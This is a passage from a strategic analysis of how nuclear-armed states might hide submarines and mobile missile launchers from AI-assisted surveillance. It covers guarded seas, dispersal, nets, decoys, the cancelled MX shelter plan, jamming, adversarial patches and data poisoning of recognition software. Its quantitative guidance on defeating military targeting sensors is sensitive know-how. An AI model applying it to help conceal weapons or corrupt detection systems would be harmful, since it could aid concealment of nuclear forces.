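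Two of Stefanick's assumptions may not hold. He expects the United States, Russia and China to improve their sensors and software at about the same pace, so a large American lead in AI would weaken his argument about Russian and Chinese waters. He also assumes that the guard keeps enough control of the air and sea surface to use its ships and aircraft. In a long war, attacks on cables, airfields and shore stations could gradually disable the network.

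Staying near home also limits what the missiles can hit. CSIS says that even China's newest submarine-launched missile cannot reach most of the United States from protected waters, while Erickson says it can reach large parts of the country from suitable patrol areas. Both may be right, because the Yellow Sea and the Bohai Gulf are closer to the United States than the South China Sea is. But the Bohai Gulf is very shallow, which gives a submarine less room to hide.

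### Conventional war in protected waters

Guarded seas tie down forces on both sides. The search that Stefanick describes would take 20 American attack submarines, ten against Russia and ten against China, or two-fifths of the 50 the Navy had in 2022. The United States would also want those submarines to sink an invasion fleet near Taiwan and protect its aircraft carriers.

American planners are already looking for ways through the defences. The Hudson Institute's *Fighting into the Bastions* proposes that drones secretly map the seabed sensors before a war, and that American forces then jam or destroy them to let attack submarines in. The institute expects most of the equipment to be available within five years. The intruder would also be risking expensive submarines. The Congressional Budget Office, which the Hudson Institute cites, expects America's next attack submarine to cost about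 $6.2 billion, or 20 times the announced price of the Chinese network.

Such an operation would make Beijing more likely to mistake a conventional attack for one on its nuclear deterrent, because the same sensors protect China's conventional and nuclear forces. Stefanick quotes a recent study of Chinese strategy that suggests limiting operations against Chinese missile submarines and the forces that support them, even if that somewhat reduces America's conventional advantage. Such limits would reduce the danger, but crews could still mistake one kind of submarine for another.

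China could itself lower the risk of accidental escalation by keeping its missile submarines away from the waters where it expects to fight over Taiwan. Quieter submarines would also help, because they would need fewer attack submarines and surface ships to guard them. Guarded waters for missile submarines are a good investment for Russia and China now, but they carry a greater risk of accidental escalation than any other measure at sea.

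### Dispersing launchers before a crisis

Li describes two ways to use mobile launchers. A country can send them out when a crisis becomes dangerous and keep them moving, or it can relocate them periodically in peacetime and hide them at new sites. Waiting for a crisis requires less fuel and fewer guards and causes less wear, but it leaves nearly the whole force in known garrisons in peacetime. This is why so few Chinese launchers survive a peacetime attack in CSIS's calculations.

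Keeping even a few launchers out of garrison helps a great deal. Suppose a country always hides five of its 20 launchers, and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each hidden one. Even if the attacker destroys all 15 in garrison, it has only a 59 per cent chance of destroying all five hidden ones. But the hidden launchers must have warheads, or they cannot retaliate promptly. Li points out that China can drive its launchers through populated areas because they carry no nuclear warheads. If the warheads stay in central storage, an attacker can ignore the launchers and watch the storage sites and the roads leading out of them.

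Dispersing launchers in a crisis is the most dangerous measure on land, because it can provoke the attack it is meant to protect them from. Launchers leaving their garrisons look much the same whether the government wants to protect them or fire them. According to Li, China's strategy relies on showing in a crisis that some of its weapons would survive, but a rival that watches the launchers leave can try to follow them.

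Regular peacetime rotation reduces this danger. A rival that usually sees a quarter of the garages empty will be less alarmed when it sees a third empty. Rotation costs more and exposes nuclear weapons to more road accidents and theft, so it suits countries with good security and plenty of territory. Pakistan and North Korea would gain the most protection from it, but Pakistan in particular would have to give up much of the safety that comes from storing warheads separately.

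### Tunnels, nets and faster vehicles

An attacker that cannot see into a tunnel can look for the entrances and try to block them. CSIS notes that the United States has shown it can attack deeply buried sites, or deny access to them, with conventional weapons. Adding exits makes it harder to trap the force. If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of blocking each of four independent exits, it has a 66 per cent chance of blocking them all. Tunnels reduce tension in peacetime because the force does not have to move, but a conventional attack that began sealing them could push a government to fire its missiles before they were trapped.

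Nets are quicker and probably much cheaper. JED's *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2022) says that multispectral camouflage can reduce what cameras, radar and heat sensors pick up "to some extent", and that companies have sold it for more than two decades. Better recognition software may see through a thin net, so planners should not rely on a net alone to hide a vehicle. Netting a long stretch of road also forces the attacker to guess where the launcher is under it.

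The length of netted road matters more than the number of nets. By Li's figures, one 100-kiloton warhead covers about 5.8 kilometres of road. To make an attacker use eight warheads on each launcher, a country would need about 46 kilometres of netted road per launcher, or 930 kilometres for a force of 20. If all 20 launchers shared 200 kilometres, 35 warheads would cover all of it. Putting up nets during a crisis could be taken as a sign of war, but those that have been up for years are unlikely to alarm anyone.

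Faster vehicles also enlarge the area an attacker must target. An attacker that can see a launcher until the moment of firing needs eight warheads to destroy it if it moves at 40 km/h and 18 if it moves at 60 km/h, because the area the launcher can reach grows with the square of its speed. But speed also makes a launcher easier to follow, because moving-target radar detects fast vehicles more easily than slow ones. Weight is another limit. Li estimates that a DF-31 launcher with its missile is 18 metres long and weighs about 56 tonnes, roughly the most that Chinese road rules allow. Li suggests that China may have accepted a smaller warhead and a shorter range to keep it that light.

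### Satellite gaps, radio silence and disguise

Launchers can move only between satellite passes with little more than accurate orbital predictions and discipline, but this becomes harder as the number of satellites grows. A launcher travelling 200 kilometres at 40 km/h needs about 30 hiding places along its route if the gaps between passes last ten minutes, and about 100 if they last three. This adds little risk of escalation because it changes when launchers move rather than how many are out.

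Radio silence protects against signal interception. Fetter and Sankaran list landlines, laser links and very short transmissions that change frequency as ways to avoid interception. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, argued in September 2026 that forces within reach of an enemy's long-range weapons need to manage their emissions much better. AI can help match even brief signals to a particular unit, so sending nothing is safest. A silent launcher can still receive orders, but its commanders will not know whether it has broken down or come under attack. A force that suddenly goes quiet may also worry a rival, so crews should practise silence routinely.

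Making a launcher look like an ordinary lorry could defeat image recognition altogether. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile inside a vehicle that looked identical to a common articulated lorry. Fetter and Sankaran think even the sharpest satellite pictures could not have picked it out from hundreds of thousands of real lorries. Atashjameh, writing for Marine Corps University, says Iran built launchers on commercial truck chassis, which were cheaper than military vehicles and easier to hide in civilian traffic. The disguise fails if a drone follows the lorry from its base. It also endangers civilian drivers, because an attacker that cannot tell the vehicles apart may strike them all.

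### How hiding fails

Many of these measures fail if crews fall into habits. If a crew always parks near the same bridge, a rival's software can learn the pattern even from poor pictures. Choosing routes and sites at random removes the pattern, as long as commanders don't go back to the convenient ones. Keeping countermeasures out of exercises leaves a rival uncertain about them, but crews who never practise with them may use them badly.

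People can also give a hiding place away. Israel infiltrated the Iranian military and smuggled drones into the country before its attack in June 2025. According to CSIS, the first two waves of Iranian retaliation had 150 missiles, and the next waves had only tens. Better nets or quieter radios do not help against an informer who knows where the launchers are. A government can limit the damage by telling each crew only about its own sites and keeping personal phones away from the sites.

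Bases are a weakness for every mobile force. Ukraine planned its drone attack on Russian bombers for 18 months and hit about 40 aircraft. Some experts think the attack damaged or destroyed up to 70 per cent of Russia's operational strategic bombers. CSIS considers better protection for American bombers stabilising, because it would help them survive without threatening China's ability to retaliate. Mobile missiles are similarly vulnerable at their depots. Kemp's *Countering Mobile Missiles* recommends attacking the whole launch cycle, including the support that launchers depend on. Even if a country spreads its launchers over a thousand kilometres, servicing them all in one workshop gives an attacker an easy target.

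Choke points are harder to fix because geography creates them. Russian submarines heading for the Atlantic have to pass Norwegian sensors, and Chinese ones heading for the Pacific have to pass American and Japanese ones. Finland's entry into NATO has put alliance territory within 200 kilometres of some of Russia's most sensitive submarine bases. Submarines with longer-range missiles can avoid these choke points, but only by staying in smaller seas that an enemy already knows to search. On land, the choke points are bridges strong enough to carry a 56-tonne launcher. Strengthening more bridges in peacetime would give crews more routes, and ordinary lorries could use the bridges too.

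## Investing in decoys

Decoys give an attacker false targets. A decoy may absorb a warhead meant for a real launcher or waste hours of the attacker's search time. Once an attacker knows that decoys exist, it has reason to doubt even its correct detections. The main kinds are dummy launchers, devices that imitate the sound of a submarine, and shelters or silos that may be empty. Decoys that fly alongside warheads protect them from interceptors but don't protect forces from a first strike.

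### How many decoys are enough

Suppose a country has 50 launchers and 200 perfect decoys, and an attacker has found all 250 but has only 150 weapons. The attacker has to choose targets at random, so it hits 60 per cent of them and about 20 launchers survive. Without the decoys, it could have destroyed all 50 launchers and had 100 weapons left.

Now suppose the attacker's software rejects half the decoys and keeps 95 per cent of the real launchers on the target list. The list shrinks to about 148 objects, and 150 weapons can cover all of them. Only the two or three launchers that the software misclassified as decoys survive. If the defender doubles the decoys to 400, the list grows to about 248 objects and about 21 launchers survive.

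As long as the target list is longer than the supply of weapons, the expected number of survivors is:

L × (1 − kW / (kL + (1 − r)D))

L is the number of launchers, D the number of decoys and W the number of weapons. The software keeps a share k of the launchers on the list and rejects a share r of the decoys. The defender's protection therefore depends on (1 − r)D, the number of decoys left on the list. Throughout the table, k is 95 per cent, and the attacker fires any spare weapons at random at the objects the software rejected.

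| Share of decoys rejected | Survivors with 200 decoys | Survivors with 400 decoys | Decoys needed for 20 survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (no software) | 20 | 33 | 200 |
| 50% | 2 or 3 | 21 | 380 |
| 75% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | 760 |
| 90% | about 1 | about 2 | 1,900 |
| 99% | about 1 | about 2 | 19,000 |

A defender can make up for mediocre decoys with larger numbers, but only up to a point. If the attacker's software improves from rejecting 90 per cent of the decoys to rejecting 99 per cent, the defender needs ten times as many to have the same number accepted as real. A large stock of crude decoys could therefore lose most of its value after one software update, without the defender knowing.

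The calculation favours the attacker by assuming that every weapon destroys its target. If one weapon in five failed, about 12 launchers would survive in the second case instead of two or three. The calculation also assumes that each target requires only one weapon, whereas a moving launcher could require eight or more warheads.

An attacker who cannot tolerate any survivors also needs the software to keep every real launcher on the list. If the software's errors are independent, its chance of keeping all 50 is only 8 per cent. A more lenient setting would raise that chance but also let more decoys through. Even a decoy that the software usually rejects may therefore help to deter a disarming strike.

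### What Ukraine's decoys have achieved

Two American air-defence officers, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describe how Ukraine protects its Patriot systems with decoys. Its troops build copies from painted wood, metal and parts of broken equipment. A team stays near each copy, moves the false radar and launchers, and tends to the site after a strike as if the damage were real. The real units transmit as little as possible, so a silent decoy does not look suspicious.

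Russian officials claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems by May 2025 and as many as five more later that year. Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October 2025 and was still using Patriots. The officers take this as proof that the decoys work, but some of the claims may have been exaggerated. *Next-Generation Decoys for the Marine Corps* (Rivero, 2024) reports that Russia offered bounties for destroying Western equipment, which encouraged hasty attacks and dishonest reports.

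A video that Rivero describes is better evidence because it shows how one decoy worked. A Russian drone lost sight of a real M270 rocket launcher it was following, then searched a line of trees and found a decoy. Russian forces fired an Iskander missile, which can cost more than $3 million, at the decoy. It probably came from the Czech company Inflatech, whose products imitate how equipment looks to cameras, radar and heat sensors. Rivero says that such decoys take days to make and cost a fraction of the price of the real equipment, but gives no figure. The exact ratio of the missile's cost to the decoy's is therefore unknown, though it clearly favoured Ukraine in this case.

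### Why nuclear decoys are harder

Ukraine's experience applies only partly to nuclear forces. Jamming and air defences have pushed both sides towards cheap drones with low-resolution video, on which a wooden model of a radar can look real. A country planning a disarming strike could study its targets for months with its best satellites and compare data from several kinds of sensor. A decoy with an 80 per cent chance of fooling each of three independent sensors has only a 51 per cent chance of fooling all three.

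Decoys would also have to be much farther apart to protect launchers from nuclear warheads than from conventional missiles. A conventional missile that hits a decoy may leave a real launcher a few hundred metres away undamaged, but Li uses an estimate that one 100-kiloton warhead could destroy a launcher and a decoy almost six kilometres apart. In small countries, a shortage of suitable roads may limit the number of decoys before money does.

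To be convincing, a dummy launcher needs the same support vehicles as a real one. With four or more per launcher, 200 full decoy convoys would need at least 800 support vehicles and their crews. A country could save money by using decoys only to imitate launchers parked under nets, but a rival's software might learn that real launchers always have a fuel tanker nearby.

A decoy also does little good if the attacker has tracked the real launcher continuously since it left its garrison. The defender first has to make the attacker lose track of it, for instance by driving the launcher and several decoys into a tunnel and sending them out by different exits. Tunnels and decoys are therefore worth more together than separately.

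In one respect, decoys can protect nuclear forces more easily than conventional ones. Russia could waste an Iskander missile on a decoy and try again the next day, but a country that attempted a disarming strike and guessed wrong would face retaliation. The defender therefore only has to leave enough doubt to prevent the attack.

Ryan and Singer (2025), in *The Future of Deception in War*, distinguish deception that increases an enemy's uncertainty from deception that makes it confident of something false. The second kind is dangerous for nuclear deterrence. A rival that mistook decoys for launchers might think it had located the whole force when several real launchers were still hidden, and might attack as a result. Secret decoys can save weapons once a war starts, but they can't deter a rival that doesn't suspect they exist. A government should therefore let its rivals know that it has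 good decoys without revealing which apparent launchers are fake.

Nuclear decoys have at least one precedent, the six dummy SS-4 missiles that Rivero says the Soviet Union used during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Chinese doctrine today stresses decoys, camouflage and false communications, and makes commanders personally responsible for deception plans, according to Ryan and Singer. Little public evidence shows how many dummy nuclear launchers any country has or how well they would fool modern software.

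### Decoys that sound like submarines

A navy can record one of its own submarines and play the sound through an underwater loudspeaker. Stefanick explains that shallow water helps the deception, because it weakens the high frequencies that might distinguish a decoy from a submarine at long range. Russia's Surrogat escort drone is also supposed to imitate a submarine and lay a false trail. Its designers have made their claims public, but no independent evidence shows how well it works.

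Decoys slow a search by making hunters stop to investigate. If a hunter meets f false contacts per hour of searching and spends h hours on each, the search takes about 1 + f × h times as long. Stefanick notes that when f × h is far below one, false contacts alone make little difference.

In Stefanick's example, each missile submarine has a patrol area of 600,000 square kilometres, and each hunter sweeps 200 square kilometres an hour. If the area also contained ten decoys no louder than the submarine, a hunter would meet one about every 300 hours. If each decoy took ten hours to investigate, the search would take only 3 per cent longer. Doubling the search time would require about 300 decoys in each area.

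Louder decoys would be far more effective, because on passive sonar a loud decoy far away can resemble a quiet submarine nearby. If hunters could hear each decoy from 50 kilometres and spent a day investigating it, 25 decoys per area would double the search time. The decoys would have to keep moving, or the hunters could mark their positions and ignore them.

Even a few good decoys could make it much harder to follow every missile submarine at once. Suppose ten attack submarines have found five missile submarines and ten decoys but cannot tell them apart. If each attack submarine can follow only one contact, the chance that they are following all five missile submarines is about 8 per cent. Decoys could also help Britain, which has one boat on patrol. If that boat left port with three convincing decoys, a single pursuer choosing at random would have a one-in-four chance of following it.

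AI could help hunters notice that a looped recording repeats itself, but it could also help defenders generate sound that never repeats. Two RAND researchers suggest that deception may be AI's "killer app" in war, but Stefanick expects generated sound to be only an improvement on simple recordings, because those already work fairly well. Hunters who combine sensors are a more serious problem. A loudspeaker has no large steel hull, so a magnetic detector or active sonar could expose it at close range. But hunters in protected waters can rarely risk using active sonar, so acoustic decoys are most useful to countries like Russia and China that keep their submarines near home.

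Many of the submarine decoys that navies buy today can help a submarine only after an enemy has found it and fired a torpedo. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy asks Ultra Maritime for MK3 and MK4 torpedo defense countermeasures* (2026), for example, reports a $59.6 million American contract for devices that mislead or jam torpedoes. Such decoys are also becoming dated. In Marine Technology News' *New Generation Acoustic Device Countermeasure Under Development* (2026), Ultra Maritime says that newer torpedoes easily outmanoeuvre traditional decoys. The company has an interest in saying so because it is developing the replacement, but better torpedo software would probably have this effect.

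Drones could carry decoys that mislead a search. Lockheed Martin advertises its new Lamprey underwater drone partly for this purpose (Army Recognition, 2026). A buyer should ask for trials against the navy's best sonar operators and software before ordering a fleet.

### The American plan for 4,600 shelters

The United States once planned to protect its newest land-based missiles mainly with decoys. In 1979 President Carter's administration decided to spread 200 MX missiles, each with ten warheads, among 4,600 concrete shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah. *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, explains how the plan would have worked.

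Each missile would have its own cluster of 23 shelters, about a mile apart. A large truck would move the missile and 22 dummies between the shelters, so an observer could not tell which one held the missile. The shelters would have to withstand explosions at neighbouring shelters, but not a direct hit. To be sure of attacking one missile, the Soviet Union would have to aim at all 23 shelters.

OTA calculated how many shelters would be needed for 100 missiles to survive attacks of different sizes, assuming that 85 per cent of Soviet warheads reached and destroyed their targets. Its cost estimates, in 1980 dollars, cover construction and operation.

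| Missiles | Shelters | Soviet warheads used against them | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4,600 | 2,700 | $43.5 billion |
| 360 | 8,250 | 7,000 | $62.4 billion |
| 550 | 12,500 | 12,000 | $82.6 billion |

OTA thought the Soviet Union could have 7,000 warheads available for such an attack by 1990. On the same assumptions, the original 4,600 shelters would then have saved only about 17 missiles. At the planned rate of roughly 100 new shelters a month, builders would not have reached 8,250 until 1992. Building faster would have required a decision by about 1983, before the United States was likely to know what the Soviet Union was doing. GAO told Congress in 1981 that nobody could predict the system's final size or cost.

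Keeping the missiles' locations secret was at least as hard. OTA lists ten kinds of physical evidence that could reveal a missile:

- its weight, through vibrations and a slight tilt of the ground
- heat from its equipment
- sound
- visible signs, such as the way a loaded truck sways
- traces of chemicals
- radiation from the warheads
- radar reflections
- gravity
- magnetism
- radio and electrical signals

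The dummies would have had to match or mask all of these. People could also reveal where the missile was, so after maintenance the truck would have had to visit every shelter in a cluster and either leave the missile or pretend to. The public could have come fairly close to the shelters, and one working sensor hidden beside the road in the middle of a cluster could have shown which half held the missile.

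OTA called keeping the missiles' locations secret the equivalent of a new technology and said that nobody could trust it before full-scale trials. Even then, doubts might remain. If the Soviet Union had learned every location, it could have attacked all 200 missiles with as few as 200 warheads, and the United States might not have known that the locations had been discovered. AI would make the missiles harder to hide today, because software can search for faint patterns across years of readings from many cheap sensors.

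President Reagan cancelled the plan on 2 October 1981. In his statement, he called the shelters "just as vulnerable as the existing Minuteman silos" (Reagan Library, 1981). OTA's figures support him only if the Soviet Union had kept adding warheads or had discovered where the missiles were. Money was another consideration. According to a report published alongside *Diverse locals question policy* (Hunt, 1981), the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, expected to spend $16–17 billion less on the MX over six years than under Carter's plan.

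Local opposition probably mattered too. OTA warned that construction could ruin thousands of square miles of grazing land and bring up to 250,000 people into thinly populated areas. Time's *Wanted* reports that the Mormon church asked the government not to put the missiles in Utah and Nevada. According to EBSCO, ranchers sued, and Reagan met Senators Paul Laxalt of Nevada and Jake Garn of Utah before announcing the decision.

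OTA estimated that keeping 100 MX missiles at sea on small submarines would have cost roughly as much as the 4,600 shelters, but more Soviet warheads would not have forced the United States to buy more submarines. Empty shelters are a poor investment against a rival that can add warheads cheaply, but they make more sense against one with few warheads to spare.

### When a decoy counts as a weapon

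A rival that cannot tell decoys from launchers could respond to 50 launchers and 200 decoys by preparing for 250 launchers. OTA expected the MX plan to tempt the Soviet Union to build more warheads, although it thought a very fast American construction programme might instead persuade Moscow that building more was pointless.

China's new silo fields, which seem to be only partly loaded, could create the same problem. An attacker that does not know which silos hold missiles has to aim at all of them, whether or not China intends the empty ones as decoys. But American planners also have to consider that China could fill the empty silos. A dummy truck is less threatening in the long run because it can never fire a missile.

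Decoys can also make a crisis more alarming. If 200 dummies left their garrisons along with 50 launchers, a rival might mistake this for a far larger mobilisation, unless regular peacetime exercises had made the sight familiar. A government that relies on decoys may also feel pressure to fire first if it suddenly suspects that its rival can tell them from real launchers.

If deterrence fails, decoys draw nuclear weapons onto the defender's own territory. OTA estimated that fallout from an attack on the MX shelters could kill fewer than 5 million people or more than 20 million, depending on the wind. A country should keep decoys far from cities, even though traffic and buildings would help hide them.

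Decoys complicate arms control because treaty inspectors need to know how many real missiles there are, while an attacker must not learn where they are. The MX plan tried to satisfy both needs. Earth barriers would have kept each missile in its own cluster, and hatches in the shelter roofs could have opened to let satellites check the contents. Crews could then have moved everything again. GAO thought the hatches were unnecessary because the main verification method should already have prevented the United States from adding missiles undetected. OTA found that dropping the hatches and merging the clusters might save nearly $2 billion but would make it harder to check for cheating. It concluded that a limit on missiles could be verified if engineers designed the system for verification from the beginning.

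A future treaty could use random inspections to check how many launchers a country has among its decoys, although New START has expired and no agreement now exists to which such inspections could be added. Suppose a country declares 50 launchers among 250 objects and inspectors examine 25 at random. If the declaration is true, they should find about five launchers, and would find ten or more only about 1 per cent of the time. If the country actually had 100 launchers, they would find at least ten in a little over half of such inspections, so they would need repeated inspections to be confident of detecting the violation. After each visit, crews could shuffle the launchers and decoys under cover so that the results would not reveal where the launchers are.

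## Investing in misleading sensors and their software

A decoy gives a sensor a false target. A defender can also interfere with what the sensor records or how software interprets the recording. Most equipment for such interference is much smaller than a launcher and cannot destroy weapons. But some of it works against satellites, and a rival may depend on similar satellites to warn of an attack.

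### Jamming, dazzling and false signals

Jamming drowns a signal in noise. A radar satellite sends out a pulse and detects the echo, which is extremely faint after travelling to the ground and back. A jammer's signal travels only one way, so even a small transmitter can hide everything near it. Dazzling does much the same to a camera by shining a laser into the satellite's telescope. Lasers don't affect radar, so a defender watched by both kinds of satellite needs both kinds of equipment.

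False signals include radar echoes from vehicles that do not exist and radio traffic from an imaginary convoy. At sea, a loud noise source can imitate a submarine or mask a real one. Making the background noise four times as loud protects a submarine about as well as making the submarine a quarter as loud. But hunters can use the noise to decide where to search, so the defender also has to make noise in waters where it has no submarines.

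*Hedge with Non-Kinetic Defense*, by a US naval officer named Keating, recommends about 100 small jammer and dazzler packages across the Western Pacific, enough for every major American and allied port and airfield. China would then struggle to tell which ships and aircraft were there, or whether its missiles had hit them. The Navy would keep the packages in storage until a crisis. Keating calls them relatively inexpensive but gives no price.

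The proposal is for a conventional war, and it suits ports better than mobile launchers. Each package would cover about one square nautical mile. By Li's figures, a launcher that has driven unseen for half an hour could be anywhere on about 214 kilometres of road, and jamming all of it would take about 115 packages. A defender with only a few packages would reveal the launcher's position unless it also jammed places where it had nothing to hide.

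Drones are a better target for jamming where they are the main threat, as they might be over North Korea. A drone has to send its video back to its operators, and a defender can try to block that link. Jamming will work less well as drones become able to recognise and follow a launcher without help.

### Two weaknesses of machine learning

Recognition software scores an image by patterns that separated launchers from other objects in its training examples. Some of those patterns mean nothing to people. Engineers can therefore search for a design, printed on a patch or painted over a vehicle, that lowers the score below the threshold for detection. An analyst would still see a vehicle, perhaps an oddly painted one, but if software discards most images before an analyst looks at them, the vehicle may go unnoticed.

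The other weakness is in the training examples. A rival's software learns what launchers look like partly from what their owner lets satellites see. If crews spent years parking launchers under covers of one shape beside the same escort vehicles, the software might rely on those cues, and the crews could stop using them in a crisis. This is a form of data poisoning, which means corrupting the examples a program learns from.

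Data poisoning seems promising for launchers because real images of them are so rare that a few hundred staged ones could make up much of a rival's collection. Radar images are especially scarce, since they are costly to collect and many operational ones are confidential (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, *SAIPAS*, 2025). That secrecy also prevents the defender from finding out whether the staging has worked. There is very little public evidence that one state could do this to another's surveillance software, so the case for it rests mostly on reasoning.

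### What happens outdoors

Researchers have tested altered appearances much more, and the designs usually work less well in physical tests than on a computer. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report tests with printed patches on cars, filmed from about 40 metres above a side street and 60 metres above a car park. With a patch on the roof, the software's confidence that a car was present fell to 20–34 per cent of its normal level in the street and 21–75 per cent in the car park. Strips laid around the car had worked best on the computer, but in the street confidence fell only to 43–75 per cent of normal, perhaps because small errors in placing the strips matter more.

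These outdoor figures predate Woo and Lee's paper, which credits the table to a 2022 study by Du and colleagues. The designers also had full knowledge of the program they were trying to fool, a 2018 detector called YOLOv3.

In the computer tests, a random pattern on a vehicle's roof lowered a standard accuracy score from 56 to 20, while the specially designed pattern lowered it to 6. Much of the benefit may therefore come from covering the vehicle's familiar features, which ordinary paint and netting also do.

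Viewing angle and distance strongly affect whether a printed pattern fools the software. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) tested printed patches on road signs, books and similar objects in seven real scenes. The patches fooled the software in 61 to 63 per cent of images taken nearly head-on from within three metres, but in only 20 to 25 per cent of those taken from farther away. They almost never worked in close images taken from a steep angle. The three-metre limit does not apply directly to satellites, because the effect depends on how large the pattern appears in the image. Angle remains a problem, however, because a launcher's crew cannot choose the angle from which a satellite views it.

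Camouflage that covers a whole vehicle works better when the viewing angle changes. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a pattern designed against several detectors at once. On a 1:18 scale model, it succeeded in 66 to 73 per cent of tests against three families of detector, a lower rate than in simulation. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) also reports patterns that worked against detectors they were not designed for, but its physical test consisted of projecting the patterns onto small models and photographing the result with a smartphone.

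### Several sensors and unfamiliar software

A country planning a disarming strike would combine several kinds of sensor and keep its software secret. Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *MEC-Patch*, come closest to testing both conditions together. They simulated patches made of materials that differ in colour and in how strongly they give off heat, so that one patch could mislead ordinary and infrared cameras at once. The patches succeeded in 64 to 86 per cent of cases against the detectors they were designed for, and in 36 to 63 per cent against other detectors. The newest of the five detectors was the hardest to fool with patches designed for another, at 36 to 41 per cent. A defender should therefore expect results near the bottom of the range against a modern detector it has never seen.

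Sensor fusion helps the attacker less than one might expect. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulated interference with one sensor at a time in five programs that combine cameras and radar. Disturbing the camera images alone did severe damage, because the programs relied mainly on them, while disturbing the radar data did much less. Calculations that multiply the chances of fooling each sensor separately may therefore underestimate the defender's chances. But the paper also proposes remedies, such as checking whether the sensors agree and giving less weight to any that seems unreliable, and a careful military would probably adopt them.

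Fooling two sensors at once is harder but seems possible. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) presents specially shaped objects that mislead both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on self-driving cars, finds that researchers have studied attacks on single sensors well, but have studied attacks on systems that combine data from several sensors much less.

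The biggest gap concerns radar satellites, on which most of the argument about mobile launchers depends. Lemeire and colleagues simulated metal reflectors placed on and around a target. Using four reflectors, they fooled one recognition program in 69 per cent of cases without knowing the satellite's viewing angle, but with full knowledge of the program. They say nobody has yet demonstrated such an attack on a real radar. The idea is still attractive because people find radar images hard to read and depend heavily on software to interpret them.

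The same research leaves out much of what a defender would need to know about a classified military system. The tests use public programs, most of them built for street scenes or aerial photographs, and none shows a full-sized missile launcher going undetected from orbit. The method in *ColorFD* (Guo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) can hide aircraft with plain coloured squares without knowledge of a detector's inner workings, but it needs to see the detector's output repeatedly, and no intelligence agency would give a rival that access. However, secret programs probably use similar methods and may have similar flaws, and outsiders cannot tell whether these similarities matter more than the gaps in the research.

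The number of images also matters. The table shows the chance that at least one of 20 launchers with altered appearances goes unnoticed in every image, assuming the result for one image does not affect the next.

| Chance of fooling the software in one image | 5 looks at each launcher | 10 looks | 20 looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 19% | 0.2% | almost none |
| 60% | 80% | 11% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | over 99% | 90% | 21% |

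A pattern that fails 40 per cent of the time can therefore protect a force from a few satellite passes but not from near-continuous coverage. The assumption of independence understates the protection, because a program that misses a pattern once may keep missing it. But the table also ignores intercepted signals, informers and every other way of finding a launcher. Altering the appearance of vehicles that already hide well is worthwhile, but it is a poor substitute for a tunnel.

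### Geist's case for the deceiver

Edward Geist, one of the two RAND researchers who ran the 2017 workshops on AI and nuclear war, makes the broadest argument for spending on deception. His book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) argues that AI can increase the "fog of war", the uncertainty about where forces are and what they are doing. Military planners have long hoped that computers would reduce it. A review of the book in *Insight Turkey* describes Geist's "fog-of-war machines", which would combine AI-generated images, imitation radio traffic, radar deception and objects designed to fool recognition software. States would then seek security by "impairing their adversaries' situational awareness".

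Lin (2025), reviewing Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, explains why Geist thinks more data will not solve the searcher's problem. One reason is that some of the data will be wrong, and analysts need a theory of which reports to distrust, which more reports from equally doubtful sources cannot supply. The other reason, from computer science, is that many different arrangements of forces could explain the same sensor readings, and the work of sorting through them can grow faster than any computer's capacity.

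The second reason is weaker than it sounds. There are about four quadrillion ways to hide 20 launchers among 60 sites, but a searcher does not have to consider them all. If the sites are independent of one another, it can judge separately whether each of the 60 holds a launcher. Lin makes a similar point more generally, that Geist's result applies to the worst case and ordinary cases may be much easier. A computer can also often find an approximate answer quickly, but that would suit a general fighting a conventional war much better than a leader planning a disarming strike, for whom finding 18 launchers out of 20 would be a failure.

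Geist's first reason is stronger. Sensor fusion catches a deception when the sensors disagree, so a deceiver has to fool all of them consistently. Software can also look for the deception. Woo and Lee cite a method that finds and removes suspicious patches without knowing their design in advance, although a later comparison found that the detector may still not work properly after patches are accurately located. A patch that appears only on launchers might even help the searcher identify them, but the defender could respond by putting the same pattern on thousands of ordinary lorries.

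Lin thinks the defender has an advantage in this contest because it knows its own forces best and can test countermeasures against a simulated attack, while the attacker has to plan without knowing what those countermeasures are. This is true of tunnels, routes and decoys, but the attacker has the advantage against tricks aimed at particular software, because it knows its own software and the defender has to guess how it works.

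The record so far supports Geist. Lin recalls that in 1996 the US Air Force's chief of staff expected that the military would be able to find and target anything moving on the Earth's surface within the first quarter of the 21st century. That period has ended, yet in 2026 many Iranian launchers survived weeks of bombing by two of the world's most capable air forces. But the future may differ. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist with Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who think a race to superintelligent AI could create temporary opportunities for a disarming strike. Geist is probably right about large forces facing a rival with similar technology. His argument is much less reassuring for a small country under constant observation, or for one whose rival has far better AI.

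### What happens when the rival retrains

A camouflage net keeps some of its value after an enemy has studied it, but a pattern designed to exploit one flaw in a program may become useless when engineers correct the flaw. Suppose a rival updates its software every three months and each update has a one-in-five chance of defeating the pattern. After two years, the chance that the pattern still works is 17 per cent. With monthly updates, it is less than 1 per cent.

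The defender probably would not know when its pattern had stopped working. It could keep several designs in reserve and repaint its launchers at random intervals, which should be cheap compared with building new ones. It should also treat the spending as a running cost, like software maintenance, and plan for its forces to survive even if every pattern fails at once. This race is less dangerous than a race to build warheads, because progress in it does not directly increase the destruction either side could cause.

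### Doubt and false confidence

As with decoys, deterrence depends most on what the rival believes afterwards. Obvious jamming lowers a rival's confidence because the rival knows it cannot see. A pattern that makes software overlook launchers may raise that confidence, because the rival sees a clear picture and does not know that anything is missing.

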